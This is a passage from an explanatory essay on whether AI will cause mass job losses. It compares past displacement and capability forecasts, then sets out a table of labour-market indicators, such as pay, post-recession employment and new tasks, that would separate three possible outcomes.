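Predictions of mass job losses have mostly come too early, and this has continued with AI. Fairlie and Wu note that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That deadline is more than three years away, but the 19 percent relative gap in the most exposed occupations is well short of a loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

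Forecasts of what AI itself can do have been too low more often than too high. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many critics accused the article of repeating company hype, but its projections for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, also turned out too low.

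The boldest forecasters were too optimistic even about capability. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, made numerical predictions about that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) considers five forecasts settled, and only one of them came true. The website collects the loudest predictions, so its score is a poor guide to typical ones. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

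We can't tell from either record what will happen to jobs. The failed alarms were about machines that could do only some of what people do. Todd's record covers only 18 months, and it is about how fast AI improves, not how employers will use it. Both patterns could also continue, with AI improving faster than most people expect while employment changes more slowly than AI developers expect. But employers are adopting AI faster than they expected. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0 percent of American workplaces now use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses predicted six months earlier.

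### What would tell the three views apart

The table sets out what each view predicts. The dates are rough, and all of them assume that AI keeps improving.

| Indicator | If most workers adapt | If some groups fare like the weavers | If people fare like horses | When it might be clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people who can't get exposed jobs | Find other work at similar pay | Get stuck in worse jobs | Find little work of any kind | 1 to 3 years |
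| Pay in the jobs that displaced workers enter | Keeps up with other pay | Falls where many people crowd in | Falls almost everywhere | 2 to 5 years |
| Employment after the next recession | Recovers | Recovers, but not for the exposed groups | Stays low while output recovers | 2 to 3 years after it ends |
| Tasks that AI creates | People do most of them | People do them, but rarely those who lost jobs | AI soon does most of them | 5 to 10 years |
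| Average real wages while output grows | Rise | Rise slowly or stagnate | Fall for years | 10 years or more |

Pay deserves more attention than it gets. Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend tracking it alongside employment and job postings, since falling demand for a kind of worker should eventually reduce what those workers are paid. The small fall in real pay in the year to November 2026 doesn't help us choose between the three views, because an ordinary burst of inflation can cause such a fall. If real pay fell for several years while output per worker grew, that would be much harder to explain unless machines were part of the cause.

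The weavers' outcome and the horses' outcome would look alike at first, because both begin with particular groups losing work or pay. They would differ in how far the losses spread. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that in August Goldman saw effects only in "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services too. All of this is still office work. If pay also began to fall in nursing, construction and other jobs that AI can't yet do, displaced office workers might be crowding into them. If robots were taking over those jobs too, the comparison with horses would become much stronger.

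Public statistics don't record why an employer left a job unfilled. Meng and Chen call for records of each employer's hiring, replacement and dismissal decisions, linked to whether the employer was already using AI. Governments would need to start collecting these records before the next recession, when employers will cut jobs for several reasons at once.
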